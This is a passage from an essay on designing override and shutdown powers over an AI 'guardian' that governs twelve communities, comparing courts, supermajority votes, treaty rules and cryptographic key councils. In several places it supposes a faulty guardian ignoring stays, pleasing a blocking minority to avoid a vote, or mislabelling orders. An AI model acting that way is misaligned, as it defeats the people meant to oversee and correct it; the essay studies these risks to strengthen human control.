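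The design also addresses holders' reluctance to shut a system down. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told Hall that people may not use a switch even when they have one, because a shutdown means losing money and competitive position. If the system needs a regular signal to keep running, they could stop it by doing nothing. But a storm, a cut cable or an attacker could also stop it. Cryptography could require several holders to approve each signal, but no committee can vote 1,440 times a day, so they would probably let a computer send it automatically. The guardian would then continue by default again, and anyone who controlled that computer could stop it.

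### How renewal gives power to a minority

A high threshold usually looks like a safeguard, and for a vote to stop the guardian it does make an override harder. For a vote to renew, a high threshold makes stopping the guardian easier. If *r* of *n* holders must agree to extend its authority, then any *n* − *r* + 1 of them can end it by refusing. With the twelve communities as holders, the same number of required votes has opposite effects:

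| Votes the rule requires | Communities needed to stop the guardian, if it continues by default | Communities needed to stop it, if it must be renewed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 12 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 of 12 | 8 | 5 |
| 9 of 12 | 9 | 4 |
| 10 of 12 | 10 | 3 |
| 12 of 12 | 12 | 1 |

Suppose the framework requires ten votes to renew the guardian, so that communities don't renew it carelessly. The three founders could then block renewal by withholding their votes together, which gives them an override that no clause grants. Like any override holder, they could demand a concession in exchange for their votes. If renewal had to be unanimous, every community, including the smallest, would have that power on its own.

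The eight allies at the river could end the guardian's authority under any renewal rule in the table, and five of them could do it if renewal required eight votes. A much lower requirement would take this power from small groups. If any five of the twelve communities could renew the guardian's authority, it would lapse only if eight refused, so the rule would work like one requiring eight votes to stop the guardian. The two rules differ only when some communities abstain or cannot be reached, and then renewal makes a stop more likely.

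That removes much of the reason to treat renewal as a separate protection against a bad guardian. Renewal still forces the communities to look at the guardian's record on a fixed date. Beyond that, its effect depends on how many refusals are needed to block it and who is likely to be absent.

### Stopping, reversing and restarting

A single threshold would not suit most uses of the override. In the laboratory case, the holders have to issue a stay overnight, when they have seen little evidence. Suppose each holder is right 70% of the time, the guardian is wrong in one challenged order out of ten, and destroying a good vaccine would be a hundred times as bad as a short, supervised delay. The expected loss is then lowest if a stay requires the agreement of four of the nine holders.

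The holders would have weeks to decide on a reversal, so they might be right 90% of the time, but permanently cancelling a sound order could do ten times as much harm as leaving a bad one in place. If the guardian is wrong as often as before, the best threshold is six votes. A general pause exposes all twelve communities at once, which is a reason to require more votes for it than for a stay, even though both are temporary.

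These sums leave out restarting, and the threshold for ending a pause also determines who can prolong it. Suppose three of nine holders can pause the guardian and seven must agree to restart it. Any three holders could then pause it and keep it off indefinitely, because the other six would be one vote short of restarting it, even though both thresholds look cautious.

An easy pause could instead expire after a few days unless a larger number of holders voted to extend it. The three could then act quickly but could not shut the guardian down by themselves, provided the rules also stopped them from ordering a new pause on the same grounds as soon as the first ended. The danger is that a guardian with the wrong goals would return to work on schedule if it persuaded enough holders that nothing was wrong.

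## Should a court hold the power?

Courts already cancel the decisions of officials far more powerful than judges, so a court is an obvious candidate to hold the override. Judges act only when somebody brings a complaint, they have to give legal reasons, and they command no soldiers or police. Alexander Hamilton argued in *Federalist* No. 78 (1788), an essay defending the proposed US constitution, that this weakness made the judiciary the least dangerous branch of government. He wrote that judges have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment" and need the executive's help even to carry out their rulings.

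A judge's stay is a selective override, the kind most useful for extortion, but the court's rules make extortion harder. Judges who wanted to expose a community would need an accomplice to challenge the order protecting it. They would then have to publish a legal argument for exposing it, which others could reuse in later cases. A corrupt judge can still write plausible reasons for a decision she has sold, but critics could examine those reasons.

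Hamilton's point about force applies less well to a guardian. In a state, officials carry out the court's orders. In the federation, the guardian would have to enforce them, and it is the party the court is trying to restrain. If a stay were only a message to the guardian, a faulty guardian could ignore it. If locks and vehicles obeyed the judges directly, the judges would have the force that Hamilton was glad they lacked. One compromise is to give the court the power only to cancel the guardian's orders. The court could add stays to a public register, which locks would check before obeying the guardian. This would let the court prevent the guardian from sealing a laboratory without giving the judges the power to seal one themselves.

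### How a stay works

Courts differ in their details, but an application to stop the laboratory's seal would go roughly like this:

1. The laboratory or its community applies. The neighbours should also have a right to speak, since they would suffer from a leak. (Under the AI Kill Switch Act, only the company could go to court.)
2. The judge asks whether serious harm will happen before the court can hear the full case, and whether a later ruling could repair it. Dead cultures meet this test. A fine usually does not, because the court can order a refund.
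3. She asks how strong the applicant's case is. Since *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), American federal courts have required an applicant to show that it is likely to win. Canadian courts usually ask only whether there is a serious question to decide, following *RJR-MacDonald* (1994).
4. She compares the harm from granting the stay with the harm from refusing it.
5. She sets terms and an end date. An American federal judge can issue an emergency order without hearing the other side, but it expires within 14 days unless she extends it. A longer order requires a hearing.
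6. Somebody carries it out. Here the locks would read the register and stay open.

The American judge Richard Posner combined the strength of the case and the balance of harms in a formula in 1986. If *P* is the chance that the applicant will eventually win, the judge should grant the order when:

*P* × (harm from wrongly refusing) > (1 − *P*) × (harm from wrongly granting)

Suppose the guardian is wrong in one challenged order out of ten, so *P* is 0.1. Suppose also that the harm from losing a good vaccine is 100 and the harm from an epidemic is 10,000, in arbitrary units. If a dangerous laboratory has a 5% chance of leaking during the stay, wrongly granting the stay does 500 units of harm on average. The left side is then 10 and the right side 450, so the judge should refuse. If the terms of the stay require guards and ban the removal of samples, and this cuts the chance of a leak to 0.1%,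 the average harm falls to 10 and the right side to 9. The judge should then grant the stay, even though she is as unsure as before about who is right.

Somebody also has to bear the loss if the stay turns out to be a mistake. Perez argues that the law must assign responsibility for a stop that fails, comes too late or should never have happened, and that talk of a kill switch hides this question among others. Courts often make an applicant promise to compensate the other side if it loses. No laboratory could compensate for the harm of an epidemic, so the terms of the stay matter much more than the promise.

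### Orders without an enforcer

The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, has often issued orders to parties far stronger than itself. Its version of a stay is a provisional measure. The judges grant one if there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm, the rights the applicant claims are at least plausible, and the court appears to have jurisdiction. The measure normally lasts until the final judgment.

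On March 2, 1999, Germany asked the International Court of Justice to stop Arizona from executing a German citizen, Walter LaGrand, the next day. American officials had not told him of his right to contact the German consulate. Within about 24 hours, and without a hearing, the judges ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to prevent the execution. The US government told its own Supreme Court that such orders were not binding. The Supreme Court declined to intervene, and Arizona executed LaGrand on March 3.

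Germany kept the case going, and in 2001 the International Court of Justice ruled that provisional measures are binding and that the United States had violated this one. Lawyers had long disagreed about whether such measures were binding, partly because the English version of the court's statute refers to measures that "ought to be taken", while the French version uses a stronger verb. The judges relied on the purpose of the power, which is to stop either side from destroying what the case is about before the court can decide it. A federation could avoid this dispute by writing that the guardian *must* obey a stay, even one it believes is mistaken.

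Governments have since obeyed some of these orders and defied others. In May 2017, the court told Pakistan not to execute Kulbhushan Jadhav, an Indian whom a Pakistani military court had convicted of spying, and Pakistan did not execute him while the case continued. In March 2022, the court voted 13 to 2 to order Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine. Russia continued the war, and its veto in the UN Security Council protected it from enforcement there.

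A government loses little by delaying an execution, but it has to give up a central aim to end an invasion. Two cases do not establish a rule, but they suggest that a guardian's obedience in ten thousand minor disputes would be weak evidence of how it would respond to a stay on the order most important to its aims.

The Ukrainian case also shows how provisional an early ruling is. Nearly two years after its order, the court decided it had no jurisdiction over the part of the case about Russia's use of force. A judge who acts quickly has to accept that she will sometimes protect a party that later loses.

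### Are courts too slow?

A final judgment can take far longer than an emergency allows. In 2019, Quebec's Bill 21 banned teachers, police officers and some other public employees from wearing religious symbols at work. A school board's challenge to the law took seven years and cost the board more than $1 million, according to CityNews' *Supreme Court of Canada upholds most of Quebec’s secularism law* (2026). Quebec's courts refused to suspend the ban in the meantime, so teachers who wanted to wear a headscarf were subject to it throughout the case.

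The objection is much weaker against stays. The order in LaGrand's case took a day, and most legal systems have a judge on call for emergencies. But a single judge is easier to corrupt than a full court. Suppose an alliance has bought three of the federation's nine judges, and the court assigns each application to a judge at random. One application has a one-in-three chance of reaching a bought judge, but if the alliance files five, the chance that at least one does is 87%. The court would need to reject repeat applications on the same facts, and a larger panel would have to confirm any emergency stay within a few days.

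### Who chooses the judges?

Instead of bribing judges, an alliance could appoint its own. The eight communities at the river hold two-thirds of the votes, and Viktor Orbán's party won the same share of seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010. The party changed the nomination rules so that it no longer needed the opposition's agreement, then enlarged the constitutional court from eleven judges to fifteen. Within about three years, it had chosen most of the judges.

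Hamilton's remedy was to let judges keep their posts as long as they behaved well. This frees a judge from the people who appointed her, but it doesn't affect whom they choose. Suppose the federation has nine judges, each serving one nine-year term, with one seat opening every year. If eight votes are enough to fill a seat, the alliance will have chosen a majority of the court after five years. The judges can therefore slow a takeover of the federation but can't prevent it indefinitely.

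Requiring ten votes would force the eight to win over two of the other communities. It would also let any three communities block every appointment. The World Trade Organization had this problem with its appeals body, whose members it appoints by consensus. The United States blocked new appointments, and since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear an appeal. Letting judges stay on until a successor arrives would keep the court open, but it would also give communities a reason to block the replacement of a judge they liked.

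A lottery would not solve the problem either. If each of the twelve communities nominated one candidate and a draw picked nine, at least five of the judges would always come from the eight allies, because the other four communities would have only four candidates. The neighbour's safety would then depend on whether judges felt free to rule against the communities that nominated them. Limiting judges to a single long term helps with this, as does banning them from taking a job from their home community afterwards.

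### When judges start making the rules

The political scientist Ran Hirschl raised a different worry in *Towards Juristocracy* (2004), a study of constitutional reform in Canada, Israel, New Zealand and South Africa. He argued that politicians often strengthened courts out of self-interest. Governing groups that expected to lose future votes, supported by business and legal elites, moved decisions to judges likely to share their views. The three founders might do the same when new communities join and outnumber them. A strong court they had staffed early could preserve their reading of the framework for decades.

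Hirschl's account is better at explaining why people create powerful courts than at predicting what every court will do. Still, vague rules would give judges a lot of discretion. If the framework forbids attacks, someone has to decide whether cutting off a neighbour's electricity is one. Police forces apply a new ruling slowly and unevenly, but a guardian could apply it in all twelve communities within the hour, so each judgment would work almost like an amendment. Rost argues that the boundaries of such an authority must be explicit and justiciable, meaning clear enough for a court to tell when the authority has crossed them. Giving judges only the power to cancel orders would limit them further, but they could still enlarge the guardian's role by upholding its broadest claims.

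A court that avoids making rules also has to enforce bad ones. Suppose the guardian shoots down a hospital's drone under the outdated rule that treats unauthorized drones as attackers. If the guardian overlooked a permit, a court can correct the mistake. If there was no permit, the guardian applied the rule properly, and the hospital should lose. A bold judge might exempt hospitals because the people who wrote the rule never had them in mind. That would be sensible, but she would be changing the rule without anyone's vote. The proper remedy is to change the rule, which a court has no authority to do.

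### Who can override the court?

Section 33 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, known as the notwithstanding clause, lets the federal parliament or a provincial legislature declare that a law will operate despite certain Charter rights. A court then cannot strike the law down for violating those rights. The New Indian Express' *Canada's top court largely upholds Quebec's secularism law* traces the clause to a compromise in the 1980s, when provinces feared that a new constitution would give too much influence to judges and the federal government.

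The text quoted in Department of Justice Canada's *Section 33* limits a declaration in two main ways. A declaration expires after five years unless the legislature passes it again. It also applies only to some rights, such as freedom of religion, legal rights and equality, and not to the right to vote, the right to move between provinces or language rights. However, a legislature can renew a declaration any number of times (Centre for Constitutional Studies, 2019). In *Ford v. Quebec* (1988), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a legislature has to follow the correct form but does not have to justify its decision.

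Patrick Taillon, a law professor at Université Laval, says in CTV News' *Quebec Appeal Court Bill 21 ruling fuels debate on notwithstanding clause* that such a clause can prevent judicial overreach, for instance if the Supreme Court reversed its position on abortion or assisted dying. The clause also answers Hirschl's worry, because voters can remove a legislature but not a court.

For many years, governments hesitated to use section 33 because they feared the political consequences. Louis-Philippe Lampron, also a law professor at Laval, said in the same article that its use became more frequent once somebody had broken the taboo. It has protected not only Bill 21 but also Ontario's limits on political advertising and Saskatchewan's rule that children under 16 need a parent's consent to change the pronouns they use at school. Alberta invoked it four times in one month of late 2025, partly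 to end a teachers' strike, as Koshan recounts in *The Notwithstanding Clause x 4 in Alberta*. According to Constitutional Theory Monitor's *Alberta proposes to invoke notwithstanding clause in three pieces of legislation*, a judge had already stayed one of the Alberta laws it protected, so the legislature overrode the stay before the court had decided the case. Rost cites the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's warning that emergency overrides tend to become normal and to expand, and the use of section 33 has followed that pattern without an emergency.

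The Supreme Court of Canada gave its latest ruling on the clause on November 27, 2026, in the school board's case. The law firm's summary Torys' *Notwithstanding, But Not Without Scrutiny* (2026) sets out how the seven judges voted:

| Question | Answer | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Did Quebec validly invoke section 33? | Yes | 7–0 |
| May a court still declare that a protected law violates rights? | Yes | 4–3 |
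| Should the court make such a declaration about Bill 21? | No | 4–3 |
| Does the Charter's guarantee of equal rights for men and women defeat the override? | No | 4–3 |
| May Quebec require elected legislators to uncover their faces? | No, because of democratic rights that section 33 cannot reach | 7–0 |

The court kept the power to criticize a law that it cannot strike down, but did not use it. Justice Martin, whose vote was decisive, agreed that courts may issue such declarations, but thought one unnecessary here because she would have struck down the ban under the equality guarantee.

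It remains uncertain whether section 33 has deeper limits. *Supreme Court upholds Quebec's secularism law* (CBA National Magazine, 2026) quotes Chief Justice Wagner as writing that it places responsibility for the merits of an override on "legislative bodies rather than on the courts". Two colleagues agreed with him that only an override's form matters. But three other judges held that no legislature may use section 33 to impair rights permanently, and Justice Martin left the question open.

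Elections are supposed to restrain the clause, since one normally falls between renewals. This has sometimes worked, as when Ontario repealed a law it had protected with the clause in 2022 after a public backlash. But Quebec's legislature renewed its override in 2024, and the party that won the provincial election a few weeks before the ruling had promised to extend the restrictions. In CityNews' *Quebec’s Bill 21 lands in the Supreme Court* (2026), Lampron points out that elections offer minorities limited protection because they are minorities.

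The rights that section 33 cannot override have been a firmer restraint. The Supreme Court struck down Ontario's advertising limits despite section 33 because they violated the right to vote, as Xtra Magazine's *Provinces’ cavalier use of Notwithstanding Clause a dangerous sign* explains. A federation that wanted a similar clause could bar it from overriding protection from attack and the right to leave.

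### The river and the laboratory

The court does well in case B. The eight communities can ask it to lift the guardian's order, but they have no legal ground, because the framework forbids what they are trying to do. A judge can't accept their two-thirds majority as an argument. They also lose little by waiting, since the river will still be there after a full hearing. The judges would refuse the stay, which would protect the neighbour even if nobody else took its side.

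The eight would do better to attack the court than to argue before it. Appointing friendly judges would take years, but if two-thirds of the communities could set aside a ruling for five years, they could take the river at once and build a dam before the override expired. Canada's clause is narrower, because a province can use it only to protect its own laws. A similar rule would let a community override the court on its own affairs but not on its neighbour's water. That rule would still be dangerous in case A, where a community could keep its laboratory open after the court had refused a stay, and people across the border would catch the disease.

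Case A is difficult for the court even without such a clause. A duty judge would have one night to weigh the guardian's readings against the claims of frightened laboratory staff. Judges struggle with disputed science even when they have years. In a 2010 case about pulp mills on the River Uruguay, two judges of the International Court of Justice complained that their colleagues had weighed conflicting scientific evidence without appointing their own experts. The federation could keep a list of independent virologists ready to advise the judge within hours. She would only need to ask them whether guards and sealed exits could contain a leak for three days, not whether the guardian was right, but they might still disagree about that scientific question.

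If they did, the result could depend on a legal test chosen years earlier. Under the American test, the laboratory would have to show overnight that it would probably win its case. It might well fail, and the vaccine would then be lost. Under the Canadian test, the laboratory would only have to raise a serious question. Almost any working laboratory could do that, including one that was about to cause an epidemic.

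## Should a supermajority of communities hold it?

If the communities held the override, the people who live under the guardian would decide whether to stop it. Under a supermajority rule, an override would take effect once a large share of the communities, such as two-thirds or three-quarters, voted for it. No single community could stop the guardian or sell an override, and there would be no judges for an alliance to appoint.

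This comes close to the equally shared control that Pettit requires. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, make a similar argument about the AI systems that governments already use to allocate welfare or process immigration claims. In their view, these systems are instruments of public power, so the people subject to that power must authorize it through communities with the standing to consent, contest or refuse.

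The communities could also correct mistakes that a court has to leave alone. For example, they could stay an order that follows the outdated drone rule because they no longer want that rule, and then amend the rule.

### The vote at the river

The problem with a supermajority is that a guardian exists partly to protect communities that would lose a vote. In case B, the eight allies are exactly two-thirds of the federation. If two-thirds is the threshold, they can lawfully cancel the order that protects their neighbour's river. Their vote is evidence that they want the water, not that the guardian made a mistake.

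Under a three-quarters rule, the alliance needs a ninth vote, which it might be able to buy. Suppose the river is worth 80 to the alliance, or 10 to each of its eight members. If they offer a ninth community an equal share, each of them still gets 8.9. The neighbour could try to outbid them, but it would have to keep all three of the other outsiders loyal, while the alliance needs only one. Raising the threshold to ten or eleven makes it harder for the alliance to buy enough votes. Only a threshold of twelve guarantees that the neighbour can block the alliance on its own.

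If only general pauses were allowed, the eight would be more cautious, but the laboratory in case A could not get a stay of its own.

### How to count the votes

So far, each community has had one vote, whatever its size. The federation could instead weight votes by population, or require both a share of the communities and a share of the people. The EU's Council of Ministers, where national governments vote on laws, requires both for most decisions. A proposal needs the support of 55% of the member states (15 of 27), and those states must contain 65% of the EU's people.

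To see how the rules differ, suppose two of the founders each have 18% of the federation's people and the third has 12%. The neighbour has 4%, and the other eight communities have 6% each. If one of the larger founders belongs to the alliance, the eight allies have 60% of the people. Their most likely recruit is the one community with 6% that is outside the alliance.

| Votes needed for an override | Do the eight allies succeed? | Do they succeed with the small outsider? | Smallest group that can block an override |
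|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of communities | Yes | Yes | Any five communities |
| Three-quarters of communities | No | Yes | Any four communities |
| Two-thirds of the people | No | No, with 66% | The two larger founders |
| 55% of communities with 65% of the people | No | Yes, with 66% | The two larger founders |

Counting population happens to protect the neighbour here because two founders are outside the alliance. If the other large founder replaced one of the small allies, the eight allies would have 72% of the people and would succeed under every rule except the one requiring three-quarters of communities.

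Each rule also lets some minority block an override that everyone else wants. If the rule counts communities equally, four small ones with 22% of the people can block a three-quarters vote. If it counts people, two founders can block it. The EU has both problems. Its thirteen smallest states have about a tenth of its people but can block a proposal together. Its three largest have nearly half, enough to block a proposal on population alone, so the treaties require any group that does so to include at least four states.

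A faulty guardian could exploit this by keeping only a blocking minority content. Under a three-quarters rule, it could guard four communities' borders well, neglect the other eight, and never face a successful vote against it.

Giving each community one vote also rewards communities for splitting. If four of the eight allies each divided in two, the alliance would have twelve of sixteen votes, or three-quarters, without recruiting anybody. In general, if *m* communities oppose an override and the threshold is a share *t* of all communities, the alliance needs *tm*/(1 − *t*) votes. Against four opponents, that is 12 votes when *t* is three-quarters and 36 when it is nine-tenths. A higher threshold requires more splitting, but an alliance that splits enough can reach any threshold short of unanimity.

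Weighting votes by population removes the reward for splitting, since two halves of a community have no more people than the whole. The double rule limits the reward, because an alliance that splits still needs 65% of the people. Another solution is to divide the old vote between the new communities. The EU does this when it counts objections from national parliaments. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, each parliament has two votes, and if it has two chambers, each chamber gets one.

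### Three treaties, three defaults

Treaties that let states vote on an inspection or a ruling differ even more in what happens when too few states vote.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can demand a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice search of a suspected site in another member state. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) must carry it out unless its 41-state Executive Council votes to stop it. *Article IX* gives the Council 12 hours to do so and requires three-quarters of all its members, or 31 votes. The Council can stop an inspection only on the grounds that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the convention.

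The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) has the opposite default. An inspection begins only if 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council approve it within 96 hours, so 22 members can prevent it by voting no or staying away. But once inspectors have started, they report within 25 days and then continue unless a majority of all Council members votes to stop them.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) makes a ruling hardest to stop. When a panel decides a trade dispute, its report takes effect unless every member present objects, so even the winner would have to object to block it. Japan's trade ministry, METI, calls this rule "negative consensus". The book chapter *Adoption and Implementation of Reports* explains that this rule distinguishes the WTO from the earlier GATT system, where adoption required consensus, so the loser could block a report.

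The table applies each rule to the guardian's orders, with the same proportions and one vote per community.

| Rule borrowed from | The guardian's order | Communities that can stop it | At the river |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons inspections | Stands unless enough communities vote against it | Any 9 of 12 | The order stands until a ninth community joins the alliance |
| Starting a test-ban inspection | Waits for 8 of 12 to approve it | Any 5 of 12, by withholding their votes | The alliance blocks it |
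| WTO panel reports | Stands unless everyone rejects it | All 12 | The neighbour can always preserve it |

As another safeguard, Article IX bars both the state that requested the inspection and the state facing it from voting. If the federation barred everyone with a stake in the river, only three communities would remain to judge the order. If it barred only the neighbour and the ally that brought the challenge, the other seven allies would have seven of the ten remaining votes, enough for two-thirds.

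The chemical weapons rule makes this trick harder because it requires three-quarters of all members, including those who can't vote, so the seven would still need nine votes. But if the federation barred all nine interested communities, nobody could collect nine votes, even against an order that was plainly wrong.

The test-ban treaty also lets its Council penalize a state that makes an abusive request. The Council can make the state pay the costs, and can suspend its right to request inspections or to sit on the Council. Similar penalties might discourage a single community from repeatedly challenging sound orders, but not the eight, who would dominate the vote on whether to punish them.

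### How often states have used these rules

The first two rules are almost untested. According to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2021), no state had requested a challenge inspection by June 2021, 24 years after the convention took effect. The Council had therefore never had to decide whether to stop one.

States did suspect violations. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) discusses the missile strike that the United States led against Syrian chemical weapons sites in 2018. It takes up a question from Paul Walker of Green Cross International, an environmental organization, who asked why the US government had not requested an inspection first if it knew enough about the sites to bomb them. The head of the OPCW called the growing number of alleged chemical attacks a great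 concern in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), but noted that his staff cannot start an investigation themselves. A federation could have the same difficulty, because somebody has to propose an override, and a small community may not want to challenge the guardian that protects it or offend the community that benefits from an order.

The test-ban treaty has never entered into force because the United States, China and several other countries that must ratify it have not done so. As a result, nobody has used its voting rule in a real case.

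WTO members have never rejected any of the many panel reports by negative consensus. The United States disliked some rulings but could not realistically get every member to reject one, so it blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, a step that needed no other member's vote. The USTR, the US government's trade office, accused the appeals body of breaking rules the members had set for it, including a 90-day limit on appeals.

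A panel's report cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, so a losing government can now suspend it indefinitely by appealing to a body with no members. Indonesia did this in December 2022, after a panel ruled against its ban on nickel ore exports. A federation that made the guardian's orders almost impossible to override would likewise need to protect everything else those orders depended on, such as the appointment of the guardian's engineers.

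### When voters ignore the permitted reasons

Article IX is meant to limit the reasons states can have for stopping an inspection, and it also sets how many must agree. An EU procedure suggests that such limits are weak when the voters themselves decide whether their reasons are allowed.

The EU is supposed to act only where its member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves, a principle called subsidiarity. Under the early-warning procedure, national parliaments have eight weeks to object that a proposed law breaks this principle. Each of the 27 parliaments has two votes, making 54 in total. If an objection gets 18 votes, known as a "yellow card", the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, has to review the proposal. It may still keep, change or withdraw the proposal, as long as it gives reasons, according to the Commission's *Subsidiarity control mechanism*. If a majority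 objects, an "orange card" can lead to a vote in the Council and the European Parliament on rejecting the proposal. The parliaments cannot object to a proposal's content, according to EU Monitor's *Orange card (subsidiary control mechanism)*.

In 2012, twelve parliaments objected to Monti II, a proposed regulation on the right to take collective action, such as strikes. This was the first time objections had passed the one-third threshold for a "yellow card". The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because the proposal lacked support in the Council, and did not accept that it broke the subsidiarity principle. Rost cites Federico Fabbrini and Katarzyna Granat, who argue that the parliaments had mostly objected to the policy itself and used the procedure for wider political purposes. Parliaments issued two more yellow cards, in 2013 and 2016, and the Commission kept both proposals.

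The parliaments' real motives did little harm because the parliaments could only force a review. If their votes had been binding, they could have cancelled a law for reasons the procedure did not allow. In the federation, the eight could declare that the guardian had exceeded its mandate at the river, and nobody could disprove it if the vote settled the question. A court could check their reasons, but the communities would then share the override with judges.

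A vote that only forces a review is much safer. If four communities could require the guardian to reconsider an order and publish its reasons, the neighbour would lose nothing, and an honest guardian might find that it had misread the laboratory's work. But a guardian with the wrong goals would confirm its order.

### Giving every community a veto

In *A Disquisition on Government*, published in 1851 after his death, the American politician John C. Calhoun argued that a numerical majority, however large, is only one part of a society and will use the government to enrich itself at the expense of the rest. He proposed a concurrent majority instead, in which each major interest has to consent separately and so has a veto.

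Calhoun was defending the slaveholding South, where millions of enslaved people had neither a vote nor a veto. His theory protected the people who ruled a minority region from the national majority, but not the people they ruled. Similarly, a community veto over overrides could protect the neighbour from the eight, but it would do nothing for a religious minority inside the neighbour's borders.

There are two ways to give communities a veto, with opposite effects. If each community can veto an override that would expose it to harm, the neighbour can keep the river order in force. If each can instead veto the guardian's orders against itself, the eight can cancel the river order as it applies to them, and the guardian can stop only communities that agree to be stopped. Calhoun supported this second kind of power when he argued that South Carolina could nullify federal tariffs within its borders.

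Mei and Broyde also want local institutions to be able to reject algorithmic systems. They have in mind systems that govern life inside a community. A community could refuse a guardian's help with its schools or welfare without endangering anybody else. An order not to invade a neighbour is different, because the neighbour suffers if the community refuses it.

Their argument draws on consociation, an idea they trace to the early modern jurist Johannes Althusius. The political scientist Arend Lijphart revived the term in the twentieth century for systems in which communities divided by ethnicity, language or culture share power but keep control of matters that deeply concern them. In his version, each group can veto decisions that threaten its vital interests.

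Critics object that vetoes cause paralysis. From 1652, a single member of Poland's parliament could end its session and cancel everything it had passed. Foreign governments bribed members to do so, and only one parliament passed any laws during the thirty-year reign of Augustus III. In Northern Ireland, a bloc of legislators can require a measure to win support from both unionists and nationalists. In 2015, a narrow majority of the assembly voted for same-sex marriage, but the motion failed because unionists had used this power. As with Monti II, politicians had used a safeguard meant for another purpose in an ordinary political dispute.

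Calhoun knew about Poland and replied that its system had lasted for two centuries. He also pointed to juries, whose twelve members usually reach a unanimous verdict because they have to. But a court can call a new jury if the first one cannot agree. If the communities deadlocked, the guardian's order would stay in force. That would help the neighbour at the river, where the order is right, but hurt anyone subject to a mistaken order.

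Belgium has a milder arrangement. If three-quarters of the French-speaking or Dutch-speaking members of a chamber of parliament declare that a bill would gravely damage relations between the language groups, they can suspend it while the cabinet spends up to thirty days preparing an opinion. A similar rule would give the neighbour a month to find allies before an override took effect, but no further protection after that.

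### One night to collect eight votes

Case A is much harder for a supermajority than for a duty judge. The laboratory has 24 hours to get votes from governments that may first have to consult their ministers or parliaments.

Suppose three communities border the laboratory and will oppose any stay because they fear a leak. The laboratory's own community supports a stay, as do the other eight, which want the vaccine. If the threshold is two-thirds, the laboratory needs its own community's vote and seven of those eight. If each of the eight has a one-in-five chance of failing to answer in time, the laboratory has only a 50% chance of getting enough votes. With a threshold of three-quarters, it needs all eight, and the chance falls to 17%. This calculation leaves out the possibility that a community changes its mind or demands extra doses in return for its vote.

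The result would also be weak evidence about the science. The three neighbours would vote no even if the laboratory were perfectly safe, and the eight might vote yes without asking how well it contains what it handles. Independent virologists could advise all twelve governments, but the communities that bear the risk and those that expect the vaccine would still have different reasons to heed the advice.

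A lower threshold for short stays would help the laboratory. If any four communities could suspend an order for three days, the laboratory's community would need only three others, and it would almost certainly find them among the eight. But four of the allies at the river could use the same rule to suspend the order against them, and three days might be enough to seize the water. The federation would have to exempt orders that stop an attack, and somebody other than the voters would have to decide which orders those were. The guardian could not be trusted to decide either, since it might describe sealing a laboratory as preventing a biological attack.

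## Should a council of key holders hold it?

A council of nine people, each holding a cryptographic key, would be easier to reach at night than eight governments. The locks and vehicles that carry out the guardian's orders would accept an override once enough members had approved it, so no one would have to relay the decision and no member could act alone. Armed forces, internet engineers and owners of digital money already use similar arrangements.

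### Splitting a secret

In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to divide a secret number among *n* people so that any *k* of them can recover it and any smaller group learns nothing. The simplest version relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and works out 7 + 3*x* for holders 1, 2 and 3, which gives 10, 13 and 16. The dealer then divides each result by 11, a prime number, and keeps the remainder. The three shares are 10, 2 and 5.

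When holders 1 and 2 compare shares, they see that the value goes from 10 to 2. On a clock with eleven numbers, going back 8 is the same as going forward 3, so the slope is 3. Going back one step from holder 1's share gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. Holder 1 can't work this out alone. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 10, 1 with a slope of 9, and so on up to 10 with a slope of 0. Since the dealer chose the slope at random, all eleven secrets are still equally likely.

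For five of nine holders, the dealer uses a curve with four random coefficients, where *s* is the secret:

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴

Five shares determine the curve, while four leave every value of *s* equally likely. Real systems replace 11 with a prime that has dozens of digits.

The key is vulnerable when the holders use it. Once five of them pool their shares, the whole key is on one computer, and anyone who copies it can use it again without them.

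Multi-signature approval avoids this. Each holder has a complete key and signs the same message separately, and the lock counts the valid signatures. Nobody assembles a master key, and the record shows who approved what. That record is important for overrides because the communities can dismiss a holder for a bad decision only if they know who made it. Secret sharing is better suited to protecting a backup.

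### Missiles and internet addresses

The two-person rule for American nuclear weapons forbids anyone from being alone with one. To launch a land-based missile, two officers in an underground control centre have to turn their switches at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally a crew in another centre has to do the same.

There is no public record of anyone launching an American nuclear missile without authority. The rule has been less reliable against carelessness. In August 2007, airmen in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Several crews skipped the checks that would have revealed the warheads, and nobody noticed the mistake for about a day and a half.

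The launch officers confirm that an order is authentic but have no say in whether it is wise, because only the president can give it. In 1973, Major Harold Hering, who was training for the job, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him. If a guardian's key holders could only confirm that a stop order came from the founders, the founders would hold the override.

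A more peaceful version protects the root zone, the top level of the directory that computers use to turn internet names into numerical addresses. Digital signatures let computers check that nobody has altered the directory's top level. ICANN, the non-profit organization that coordinates the directory, keeps the master signing key in tamper-resistant devices at two American sites. Each site has seven outside volunteers, and at least three must take part before a device can sign. Seven other people hold shares that protect the backup, and five of them are needed to restore it.

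ICANN has held these key ceremonies on camera about four times a year since 2010. Each one normally produces enough signatures for about three months. In February 2020, a jammed safe delayed a ceremony by four days, with no effect on internet users. That spring, the pandemic stopped most of the volunteers from travelling. Some mailed their keys to ICANN's staff, who produced nine months of signatures in one session.

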